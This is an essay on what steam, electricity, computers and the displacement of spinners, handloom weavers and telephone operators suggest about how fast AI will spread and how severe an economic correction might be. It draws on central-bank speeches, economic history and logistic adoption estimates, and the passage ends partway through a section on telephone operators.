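# Past technology shocks as a guide to the speed of the AI transition and the severity of an economic correction

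## What are past technology shocks used to predict about AI?

A technology shock is a new technology that changes what firms produce, how they produce it and whom they employ, faster than the economy adjusts. The British cotton trade went through two within about a lifetime. The spinning jenny of the 1760s made yarn, and therefore cloth, cheaper, so people bought more cloth and hand-loom weavers' wages rose. Then the power loom mechanised weaving as well. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) recounts what Friedrich Engels found in Manchester in the mid-19th century: weavers working 18-hour days for collapsing wages, with little other work to turn to. Weavers had gained from the first machine and lost from the second, which helps explain why people draw opposite lessons about AI from the same history.

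Most inventions don't affect the whole economy. A better bread oven, to take Kishtainy's example, makes only bakers more productive. Economists call a technology general-purpose if firms across most industries use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. The standard examples are steam power, electricity and computing. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, a speech he gave as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, Barr (2026) said he thought AI was increasingly likely to become a general-purpose technology. He added that AI may also speed up research, as computers did.

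Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the economy would be at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. A system that did most office and laboratory work more cheaply than people, in firms that had reorganised around it, would qualify, but a tool that ended up like email, which Barr calls indispensable without being revolutionary, would not. Capability alone is therefore not enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates what a system can do from its deployment, and both of these from the transformation of society. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that it cites, the median guess was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those forecasts are old by now, and rewording the question moves the dates by ten or fifteen years, but a 69-year gap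 between a capability and its full use is still long.

Three more terms, from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), describe what happens to workers. The paper models production as a set of tasks that firms assign either to people or to machines. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* gives the example of a shirt company, which has to decide this for tasks such as design, knitting, accounting and sales. Displacement is the loss of tasks or jobs to machines, as when power looms took over weaving. Reinstatement is the creation of new tasks that need people, as when telephone networks created work for operators. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. For a single firm such as the shirt company, it is the part of value added that goes to wages. If the company adds $100 of value and pays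 $60 of it in wages, its labour share is 60 percent. If a knitting machine then raises value added to $110 and cuts the wage bill to $50, the share drops to about 45 percent, even though the company is more productive.

In the model of *Automation and New Tasks*, automation always lowers the labour share (displacement) and new tasks always raise it (reinstatement). How a technology affects workers therefore depends on which effect is stronger, and for how long. In Kishtainy's reading, displacement dominated the early Industrial Revolution and reinstatement grew stronger in the 20th century.

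### How fast, and how badly

Past technology shocks are used to predict how fast AI will change the economy and how severe the adjustment will be. People often answer one of these questions with evidence about the other, but evidence that AI will spread slowly doesn't show that the adjustment will be mild. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found, in Kishtainy's summary, that steam brought Britain productivity gains only after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy. Yet hand-loom weavers lost their living during this slow transition, and wage data from another historian, Robert Allen, show that real wages stagnated for decades while output per worker rose.

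In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the pace, taking a decade instead of a century. He multiplied the two to get a hundred Industrial Revolutions, and thought even this was probably an underestimate. He gave no measurement to support either factor of ten. He uses the Industrial Revolution as a unit of size, and his comparison does not depend on how steam or factories actually spread. He also said he was a little astounded by economists who ask where AI is in the GDP figures.

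The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from how technologies spread. Their 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology says that before a better model can change society, developers must turn it into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must adapt, each at its own pace. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan said the transformation will take decades to come, using the electrification of factories as his model. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, since he and Kapoor expect profound effects and compare AI with electricity. They also hold that a breakthrough in AI should not count against their view, because they expect slow effects even if AI improves fast. How quickly firms reorganise is therefore a much better test of their view than news about what models can do. They concede that the whole thesis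 might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves.

Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), called AI's effect on employment "a slow moving tsunami, but a tsunami nonetheless" at a forum in Bangkok on 12 October 2026, according to AP's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). She estimated that AI would augment, downgrade or eliminate around 40 percent of jobs worldwide. Her image combines slow arrival with severe impact, a combination that arguments about speed alone tend to miss. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same word for something close to an illusion. They think AI adoption "feels like a tsunami" because each new capability reaches everyone at once and people must keep deciding whether to use it. With the home computer, people had years to get used to the idea while prices fell.

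On growth, Georgieva is much closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than to Hassabis. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) expects investment in AI to exceed what went into the railroads, the electricity grid and the internet. She thinks AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth for a decade. That would leave the world economy about 5 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, a far smaller gain than the Industrial Revolution produced, let alone a hundred times that gain.

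Some current comparisons with AI have little to do with technology. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, likened AI's effect on jobs to that of freer trade (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). Trade made the world richer overall, but many millions of people lost their livelihoods when manufacturers moved production to China and other developing countries. Macklem's analogy is about who bears the losses and doesn't address the speed of the transition.

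### Two kinds of correction

An economic correction is a sharp fall in asset prices, investment, employment or incomes after they have risen above what the economy could sustain. AI could cause one whether it succeeds or falls short of expectations.

An investment bust is a correction that starts when lenders and shareholders stop funding a technology because its returns disappoint. Companies borrow to build, but customers are too few or arrive too late, and when the funding stops, the suppliers of chips and buildings lose their orders. A displacement-led slump is a correction that starts when the technology works and the workers it displaces spend less. Other businesses then lose customers, and governments lose tax revenue. *IMF chief warns AI's 'slow-moving tsunami' is coming* (Fore, 2026) reports Georgieva's warning about this loss of spending and taxes.

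Barr's speech contains a version of this split. He describes three possible futures. In the first, adoption is gradual, many workers retrain and the economy avoids mass unemployment. In the second, a "jobless boom", AI agents and robots take over so much work that a large share of the population becomes essentially unemployable. In the third, AI stops improving or its funding runs out. In that case, he argues, the risk shifts from the labour market to the financial sector, as it did after the overbuilding of American railroads in the late 19th century and of fibre-optic cable around 2000.

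Output soars in his jobless boom, so it is not in itself a slump. A slump would require displaced workers to cut their spending by more than new profits and investment add, and that claim needs a separate argument.

Weak revenue at AI companies makes an investment bust more likely and a slump led by worker displacement less likely. Both could still happen over a longer period, because AI could fall behind the schedule investors paid for, ruin its early backers and still displace workers ten years later. Barr points to a mismatch in timing, since companies can build data centres faster than their customers can reorganise, and some firms now spread the cost of AI chips over five years or more, where three was usual. A bust could start without weak revenue. Georgieva also lists cyberattacks and unsettling incidents with advanced models among the things that could shake confidence.

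### Five features of comparison

Whether a past case is a good guide depends on what someone wants to learn from it. Five features matter for the speed of the change and the severity of a correction.

People argue most about speed. Adoption speed, the rate at which firms put a technology to work, determines how long workers and managers have to adjust, and Barr thinks firms may adopt AI much faster than they did earlier general-purpose technologies. Any comparison has to measure the same kind of adoption for each technology. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this is too short for people to even begin the hard part of adoption, changing how they work.

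The IMF research that Georgieva cites estimates that AI could affect about 40 percent of jobs worldwide and about 60 percent in advanced economies, whereas steam started in a much smaller part of the economy. The IMF figure includes jobs that AI would improve as well as jobs it would destroy, so it is not a forecast of job losses. In October 2026, Georgieva still saw no apparent effect on overall employment.

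Whether the weavers faced hardship or ruin depended largely on how easily they could move into other work. An economy's reallocation capacity is the rate at which it moves displaced workers into other work, and theirs was low. AI might lower it in a new way. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison, because people could turn to brain work when machines took over muscle work, and it is unclear where they will go once machines do both. Georgieva, quoted in Fore's report, has a more modest worry. She says that AI is for now shifting the demand for people without shrinking it, and that the shift may leave young graduates making coffee.

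How the boom is financed matters mainly if investment collapses, because borrowing spreads the losses to lenders. By Georgieva's figures, the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, raised their share of new investment-grade corporate borrowing from under 1 percent to 10 percent in two years. They also invest in AI developers that buy computing capacity from them. But Barr notes that most of the big companies building data centres are highly profitable, unlike many of the dot-com companies of the 1990s.

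Finally, the damage a shock does depends on which institutions are in place. Kishtainy sees this as a big difference between the early 19th century and now, since governments today have tools to influence the economy, including unemployment insurance. But they may struggle to pay for them. Georgieva warns that public debt is already high and that AI could erode the tax base. In The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026), she also fears a shift away from labour and toward capital, which in the terms above is a falling labour share.

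A single case rarely provides evidence about all five. The weavers' story is good evidence about moving between jobs but none about bond markets, while the fibre-optic bust is good evidence mainly about bond markets.

### Arguing from a handful of cases

Kishtainy lists steam, electricity and computing as the three past general-purpose technologies. He observes that computing raised productivity sooner than steam did, infers that society has become better at using new technologies, and suggests that AI will raise productivity even sooner. He may well be right, but the trend is based on very few cases, and they are not independent, since computers arrived in an economy that steam and electricity had already built.

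Scholars disagree about what happened in past technology shocks. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, argue that early digital technology mainly helped workers rather than replacing them. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in Kishtainy's account, say that many digital innovations aimed at automation and created too few new tasks. A forecast for AI that uses computing as the precedent is therefore mild if it follows Schneider and Vipond and grim if it follows Acemoglu and Restrepo.

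Hindsight is a subtler problem, because everyone who picks a case knows how it ended. People call a technology "general-purpose" only after it has spread, so the list contains no failures, and adding AI to it assumes much of what the comparison should show. Two centuries of machinery did not bring ever-rising unemployment, but this reassuring record has a similar weakness. Schneider and Vipond imagine an economist in 1750 with excellent data on the recent past and the statistical methods of the 2020s. That economist would still have failed to predict the transformation of the following century, because nothing in the data was on its scale.

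They conclude from this that the cases must match in scale, and they think the First Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent large enough. They also think its aim resembles AI's, because its inventors set out to replace muscle and dexterity, much as AI developers set out to replace cognition. Sceptics of the "normal technology" view reject this kind of matching. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that it does not follow that AI belongs with the technologies of the past. The objection seems fair on this point, since both normal and abnormal technologies could start slowly.

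History has still been useful in a crisis. Schneider and Vipond recall that Barack Obama chose Christina Romer as an adviser and kept Ben Bernanke at the Federal Reserve partly because both were experts on the Great Depression. Officials wanted to know which responses had worked then and which had made things worse, and that knowledge could help even if the crisis of 2007–09 did not repeat the Depression. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend using AI forecasts to identify situations that are plausible, damaging and poorly prepared for, without assuming that any one of them will happen.

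## Does AI spread faster than steam, electricity and computers did?

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam only matched water as a source of power for the British economy in 1830. Whether that counts as slow depends on which moments one measures between, and people often confuse four of them. Invention is the working breakthrough. First use begins when firms or workers try the technology for some task. Intensive use begins when firms have reorganised production around it. The effect on national productivity comes when the technology makes output per worker grow measurably faster across the country. People who say that AI is spreading at record speed nearly always mean first use, while those who reply that not much has happened usually mean intensive use or productivity.

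### Steam, electricity and computers

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that in 1800, three decades after Watt's patent, Britain had 35,000 horsepower of steam and 120,000 of water power. Cost was the main obstacle. A horsepower of steam cost a typical Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines burned far less coal, but they didn't pay in textile mills until engineers developed a better boiler in the early 1840s. By 1870 the yearly cost had fallen to £8 and Britain had about 2 million steam horsepower. Even then, mining and cotton used almost half of it, and farms used practically none.

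Crafts used growth accounting to estimate steam's effect on productivity. The method multiplies the growth of a type of capital by that capital's share of national income, then adds the gain from supplying its services more cheaply. Between 1850 and 1870, steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year and engines' share of national income was 1.2 percent, so the growth in horsepower added about 0.06 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Cheaper steam power added another 0.06 points and railways 0.26, for a total of 0.38. Steam's productivity gains came late because engines' share of national income was at first so small. Between 1800 and 1830, horsepower per worker was already growing by 3.9 percent a year, but engines' share was just 0.4 percent and the total contribution was only 0.02 points.

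Electricity took about half as long. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to run machinery in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). Electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in US factories in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and about 78 percent in 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over 50 percent in 1919. Productivity gains came later. In the figures Devine uses, manufacturing output per hour rose only 12 percent between 1909 and 1919, while the electric share doubled, and then rose 72 percent in the following decade.

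Paul David, an economist at Stanford, made this delay famous in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer". He wanted to explain a puzzle that another economist, Robert Solow, had described in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David answered that electricity had looked just as disappointing in 1900. According to his figures, quoted in the Faster, Please! newsletter article *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, 3 percent of homes had electric lighting at that time, two decades after the light bulb, and electric motors supplied under 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. David later defended the comparison against sceptics who argued that electrification and computerisation had little in common.

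The microprocessor dates from 1971 and the first mass-market personal computers from 1977. By 1984, 25 percent of employed Americans used a computer at work, and by 1993, 46 percent did. The productivity gains that Solow had found missing appeared soon afterwards. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, reports that information and communications technology added 0.69 percentage points a year to US growth in 1974–90 and 1.86 points in 1996–2000. The second figure comes from a boom and may overstate the technology's contribution. But even the first is larger than steam's contribution in any period, and Crafts concludes that the real paradox is why economists expected more so soon. Part of the gap arises because statistics adjust computer prices for quality, which no one has done for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adds a little under 0.2 points,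 far too little to close the gap.

Crafts estimates that steam took about 80 years after Watt's engine to have its main effect on productivity, and that electricity took about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. For computers, the lag was about 25 years, counting from the microprocessor to the late 1990s.

### Why electric motors did little at first

Before electricity, a factory typically had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts under the ceiling. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. All the shafts and belts turned all day, even if only a few machines were running. When a shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped.

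The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts that drove the machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Devine points out that manufacturers did not see this as a half measure at the time, since they already had the shafts and knew their problems. In the 1890s some firms went further and gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. Fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so the saving came to less than 1 percent of total cost.

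The large gains came with unit drive, a separate motor on each machine. It let firms arrange machines in the order of the work, run overhead cranes where the shafts had been, and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia, summarised reports from manufacturers that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power. These were enthusiasts speaking at engineering meetings, so the figures may be too high.

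Engineers thus knew about the gains two decades before the productivity surge. David and Wright attribute the delay mostly to factory owners' financial incentives. Plants built around shafts still worked, and scrapping them was unprofitable. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only from about 1914–17, partly because political changes had freed the utilities from most control by town governments. Investment boomed in the 1920s, and firms could design their new plants around unit drive. Labour had also become expensive after mass immigration from Europe ended. Industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, so firms hired more carefully and kept workers longer.

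Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, grew by 0.5 percent a year in US manufacturing in 1899–1919 and by 5.3 percent a year in 1919–29. Crafts cites an estimate from David and Wright that unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor, contributed 2.4 percentage points, or about half of the acceleration. The forty-year lag before electricity produced this surge was partly due to immigration and the regulation of utilities, so it shouldn't be assumed to apply to AI.

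### Measuring adoption speed

The share of firms or people that use a technology tends to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The standard description is the logistic curve, which the economist Zvi Griliches used in 1957 to study the spread of hybrid corn across US farms. If a is the share that has adopted and κ is the adoption speed, then

da/dt = κa(1 − a)

Adoption grows slowly at first because there are few adopters to learn from (a is small). It grows fastest when 50 percent have adopted, then slows as fewer holdouts remain (1 − a becomes small).

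The ratio of adopters to non-adopters is a/(1 − a), and on a logistic curve its natural logarithm rises by κ every year. The ratio is 1/9 at 10 percent adoption and 9 at 90 percent, an 81-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so going from 10 to 90 percent takes 4.39/κ years.

For electric drive, suppose the share was 5 percent in 1899 and 50 percent in 1919. The ratio goes from 1/19 to 1, the logarithm of 19 is 2.94, and dividing by 20 years gives a κ of about 0.15. The passage from 10 to 90 percent takes about thirty years, from 1904 to 1934. David's figure of under 5 percent fits the starting point, and the curve fits Devine's figures for other years fairly well, giving 19 percent for 1909 and 81 percent for 1929, compared with Devine's 25 and 78. But adoption slowed along the way, and the data for 1899–1909 alone would have given a κ of 0.18 and a passage of 24 years.

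The curve fits the use of computers at work less well. The share of employed Americans who used one at work rose from 25 percent in 1984 to 37 percent in 1989. A forecaster who extended the curve from those years would have predicted 74 percent for 2003, but the actual figure was 56 percent. Perhaps many jobs had little use for a computer. The general form of the curve allows for a ceiling below 100 percent, but that ceiling is hard to estimate from early data.

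The logistic curve also describes only how many people or firms have adopted a technology, not how much they use it, so a factory with one motor counts the same as a factory with a hundred. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve when the data include how intensively people use them.

Data from many countries suggest that countries are starting to use new technologies sooner after their invention. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention on average. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. It found lags of 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal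 computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

There are reasons to discount the most recent numbers. The 4G figure counts people within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Data that end in 2023 also can't show a forty-year lag for a technology launched in 2009, because the slowest countries haven't adopted it yet. And some fairly recent technologies spread slowly, with an average lag of 37 years for electric cars and 56 for solar power. Fink and colleagues suggest this may have to do with infrastructure, scalability and policy support. Even where a technology had arrived, developing economies on average used it about half as intensively as advanced ones, although they were ahead with 4G.

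### AI in late 2026

The best US data on first use come from two surveys, which *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares with older data on computers and the internet. In the first, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask workers whether they use generative AI for their job. The share of employed adults who do rose from 33 percent in mid-2024 to 45 percent in the second quarter of 2026. In the second, the Census Bureau asks firms, and 24 percent of US businesses with employees used AI in some business function in October 2026, up from 17 percent in November 2025.

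An older Census question asked only about using AI to produce goods or services. The share of firms reporting such use was 3.7 percent in September 2023 and 10 percent in October 2025. Joining these figures to those from the newer question adds a seven-point rise that came mostly from the change in wording.

The table shows the results of applying the logistic formula to these figures and to the historical ones. Each row is based on the generous assumption that everyone eventually adopts the technology.

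| What the share measures | Start | End | κ | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric share of US factory power | 5% (1899) | 50% (1919) | 0.15 | 30 |
| US workers who use a computer at work | 25% (1984) | 46% (1993) | 0.10 | 42 |
| US workers who use the internet at work | 16% (1997) | 42% (2001) | 0.33 | 13 |
| US workers who use generative AI at work | 33% (mid-2024) | 45% (mid-2026) | 0.25 | 17 |
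| US firms that use AI | 17% (Nov 2025) | 24% (Oct 2026) | 0.47 | 9 |

By this measure, workers are taking up generative AI more than twice as fast as they took up computers, but a little more slowly than they took up the internet. The internet comparison is shaky because it depends heavily on one unusual year. The internet figure jumped from 26 to 42 percent between 2000 and 2001 and was still 42 percent in 2003. The nine-year passage for firms would be very fast, but it is based on only eleven months of data, and the electric-drive case shows that the early years can be misleading.

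The comparison also depends on the starting date. Esposito and Zhang count AI from February 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator they treat as the first usable product. By that count, AI took seven years to reach 45 percent of workers. The internet took about as long from its commercial opening in 1995, and the personal computer took sixteen years. GPT-2 seems an odd choice, since hardly anyone used it for work. Counted from ChatGPT in November 2022, AI took about three and a half years. The fair comparison is then with computers counted from the IBM PC of 1981, which took twelve years. AI spread faster than computers by either count, but faster than the internet only when counted from ChatGPT.

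The Census figure measures how many firms use AI, not how much they use it. A firm that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot counts as much as one that has rebuilt its whole billing department around AI. The electric-drive series is a stricter measure because it tracks the share of factories' power that came from electric motors. The closest equivalent for AI is how often people use it. Gallup's "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work" (November 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. Even daily use can leave a firm's organisation unchanged, as when the Taftville mill installed a new motor but kept its old shafts.

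The evidence on AI's results is thinner still. In McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported at least some effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had stopped growing. Even a small effect counted, and profit at individual companies doesn't measure national productivity. Kishtainy judged at the end of 2025 that AI's contribution to national productivity had so far been modest. Given Crafts's calculations for steam, this is weak evidence against AI, because a small early effect is to be expected whether or not a technology later becomes important.

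### Will firms reorganise faster this time?

AI could spread faster than earlier technologies because it can use equipment that already exists. Factories had to wait for power stations and cheap electricity, then replace their buildings to get the full benefit. Most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection, and a supplier can deliver a better model to all of them on the same day. David and Wright attribute the slow spread of electric drive mainly to owners' unwillingness to scrap plants that still worked. That obstacle seems much weaker for AI, because a firm can try it in one department and leave the rest alone.

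AI might also help with its own installation, which no earlier technology could do; electric motors, for example, could not draw up new factory layouts. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records, convert old files and teach employees how to use it. If this works well, κ would rise as the systems improve, and forecasts based on the 2024–26 figures would underestimate how fast AI spreads.

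Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposing view, that sign-ups are a poor measure of how fast organisations change. The 2026 figures support them so far. Many people have tried AI, but far fewer use it every day, and the share of companies that see an effect on their profits is flat. Self-installation also removes only part of the delay. Esposito and Zhang give the example of an entrepreneur who builds a software product with AI. The coding may get cheaper at once, but the founder still has to find out whether anyone wants the product, make it reliable, obtain approvals and win customers. In an established firm, employees still have to check and correct the output, and their time is part of the cost of using AI.

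Liability and regulation could slow AI adoption further, though electrification shows that they can also speed adoption. Insurers charged many factories lower fire premiums after the factories installed group drive, because it removed the need for belt and shaft holes that had let fire spread between floors. Electrification reduced a risk that insurers already understood, but a hospital or bank that hands decisions to AI takes on risks that are much harder to price, and someone has to answer for the mistakes. Regulation held electricity back while towns controlled the utilities, and helped it spread once states allowed regional networks.

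AI will probably change how firms work sooner than electricity did, because much of electricity's delay came from buildings and power supply. It is much less clear whether AI will take slightly less time than computing's 25 years or far less. Computing also required firms to change their routines, and the claim that AI makes this easier still rests mostly on arguments about what AI should be able to do. Daily use and the share of companies reporting an effect on profit should start to grow faster than the number of people who have tried AI if it does speed up its own installation.

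## What happened to the workers whom earlier machines replaced?

Steam and electricity took decades to spread, but some machines wiped out an occupation within a single working life. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, Schneider estimates that around 1770 about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8 percent of the population, spun wool, cotton or flax on a wheel at home. Nearly all were women, with some children, and many spun in the months when farms didn't need them. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand had taken more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s. With machines, it took 2,000 hours in 1780 and 300 by about 1795, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*.

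Historians disagree about what happened to the spinners. J. L. and Barbara Hammond wrote in 1919 that the growing cotton trade soon absorbed them, mostly into weaving, and Acemoglu and Johnson follow that account. Schneider finds a much worse outcome in surveys from the time. Around 1770, the traveller Arthur Young reported work for women nearly everywhere he went. Of 1,563 parishes that answered a government survey on poverty in 1834, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 percent reported none.

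The employment figures support Schneider. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that Britain had 37,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1780 and 240,000 in 1820. Even if every new weaver had been a former spinner, weaving would have taken in fewer than a third of the spinners. The Hammonds may still be right about the cotton districts, where the weaving jobs were. The women of the Cotswold villages, who had spun wool for the blanket makers of Witney, had no such jobs nearby. In the 1820s the journalist William Cobbett wrote that their work was "all now gone".

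Far fewer women in the next generation worked in the textile factories than had spun by hand. In 1851 these factories employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of their workers were men and boys. Schneider thinks the loss of hand spinning was likely an important reason why women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s, though that is a lot to attribute to one cause over two centuries. His evidence for the 1830s is firmer, but it consists of local reports because nobody collected unemployment statistics.

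### Handloom weavers

Between 1793 and 1817, cheap machine-spun yarn kept handloom weavers in demand, and they earned on average nearly twice what they would have if their pay had kept its old relation to a building labourer's. Allen argues that this high pay led to the power loom. William Horrocks's loom of 1802 averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, against 65 for a good handloom weaver, and covered its costs only because weavers' wages had risen so much. At the old wages, a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete, a speed that engineers reached only around 1820.

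His figures for the industry show how long the replacement took:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Handloom weavers' pay collapsed long before their jobs disappeared. In the wage series that Acemoglu and Johnson use, a weaver earned 240 pence a week in 1806, 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence in both 1806 and 1820, so weavers went from earning double a factory wage to earning less than one. According to evidence weavers gave a parliamentary committee in 1835, a week's earnings bought about 281 pounds of food around 1800, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but only 103 pounds in 1818–25.

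Power looms can hardly explain all of the fall up to 1820, since they still wove only a tenth of the cloth. Weaving was easy to learn, and another 56,000 people had taken it up since 1806. The wartime boom had also ended. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute more of the early collapse to the power loom than seems consistent with this timing, although they also cite the historian E. H. Hunt, who dates the decisive effect of mechanisation to after 1820.

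The historian David Landes thought handloom weavers were slow to leave their trade out of stubbornness, because they valued their independence and hated factory discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson think this explains at most part of the delay. Factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, and mill owners preferred women, whom they could pay less. No other industry in Lancashire was booming. In the depression of 1825–27, perhaps half to three-quarters of handloom weavers were short of work or had none, according to The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*. The number of handloom weavers fell quickly only after 1832, when factories of all kinds were hiring. By the middle of the century, a Lancashire building labourer earned three to four times as much as the remaining handloom weavers.

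### Engels' pause

On the figures in *Engels’ pause* (Allen, 2009), the wages of British workers in general took longer than most people's working lives to catch up with output. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who had described rising output and stagnant wages in the 1840s.

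Allen's explanation is that the new technology needed a great deal of capital. Because capital was scarce, profits rose, and the owners of capital saved part of them to build more machines and mills. Wages began to keep pace around the middle of the century, once enough capital had accumulated. Meanwhile, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent to about half, and the share of profits rose from about 20 percent to over 40 percent.

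Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. He recalculates the growth of output per worker as 39 percent instead of 46. The 12 percent for wages comes from one of several competing series. Allen's own cost-of-living index gives 18 percent, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf get 35, and Gregory Clark gets 46.5, which would mean that there was no pause at all. Crafts doesn't prefer the optimists' wage data, and his main objection is to the way Allen measures labour's share. If w is the money wage, L the number of workers, p the price of output and Y the quantity of output, then

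labour share = wL / pY = (w/p) / (Y/L)

Labour's share therefore falls if w/p grows more slowly than output per worker. But p has to be the price of what Britain produced, and Allen lacked yearly data on that, so he used the cost of what workers bought. Suppose money wages and the price of food stay the same, while the price of cloth and other British products drops by 10 percent. A worker who spends everything on food is no better off, but the employer has to sell 11 percent more goods to pay the same wage. Prices in Britain moved in a similar way, with exports such as cotton cloth getting cheaper much faster than bread. Using the price of what Britain produced, Crafts finds that labour's share rose from about 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860. The share going to profits also rose, while the share going to landlords' rents fell.

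Crafts's argument about labour's share seems stronger than Allen's, since it uses price data that did not exist when Allen wrote. His figures still show little improvement in workers' standard of living. Real wages rose by under 12 percent in the fifty years from 1770, but output per worker rose by only 16 percent, so there was little growth to share. He adds that the population was growing about three times as fast as before 1770, and that in earlier centuries such growth would have cut wages sharply. The claim that machines shifted income from workers to owners is therefore the weakest part of Engels' pause.

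None of this helps the weavers. Their earnings more than halved whichever national average is correct.

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce the need for workers. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book saying that they could, and The Wire quotes his warning that machinery might "render the population redundant, and deteriorate the condition of the labourer". Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers changed his mind. He had rejected the theoretical argument for his new view when another economist, John Barton, made it in 1817. In 1819 he entered Parliament and joined its committee on poor relief, just as the weavers' protests peaked. That August, troops broke up a crowd of perhaps 60,000 in Manchester in the Peterloo Massacre. The timing fits, but Acemoglu and Johnson concede that nobody has found exactly when he changed his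 mind. They also note that the economic historian Joel Mokyr reads the new chapter more mildly, as allowing that demand for labour would recover in the long run.

Ricardo reasonably based his first opinion on cotton spinning, where new work had appeared in the next stage of production, but he was generalising from a single case.

### Telephone operators

The records for American telephone operators are much better. In 1920 operators connected nearly every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. They made up about 2 percent of the female workforce and 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women, the group that telephone companies hired from. Up to 40 percent of operators left each year, so perhaps one in seven women born around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

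Mechanical switching let callers dial for themselves. AT&T, the dominant telephone company and then the country's largest employer, began installing it in 1919. Dial service reached 32 percent of the telephones in its network by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, but the last telephones were not converted until 1978. The change was sudden for the operators in any one town. A company prepared for two or three years, then switched the exchange over in a few minutes.

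Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the staggered switch to dial telephones as a natural experiment. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. They used company archives and newspapers to date the switch in 261 cities of up to 100,000 people, and compared these with some 2,600 others that had not switched by 1940. After the switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent.

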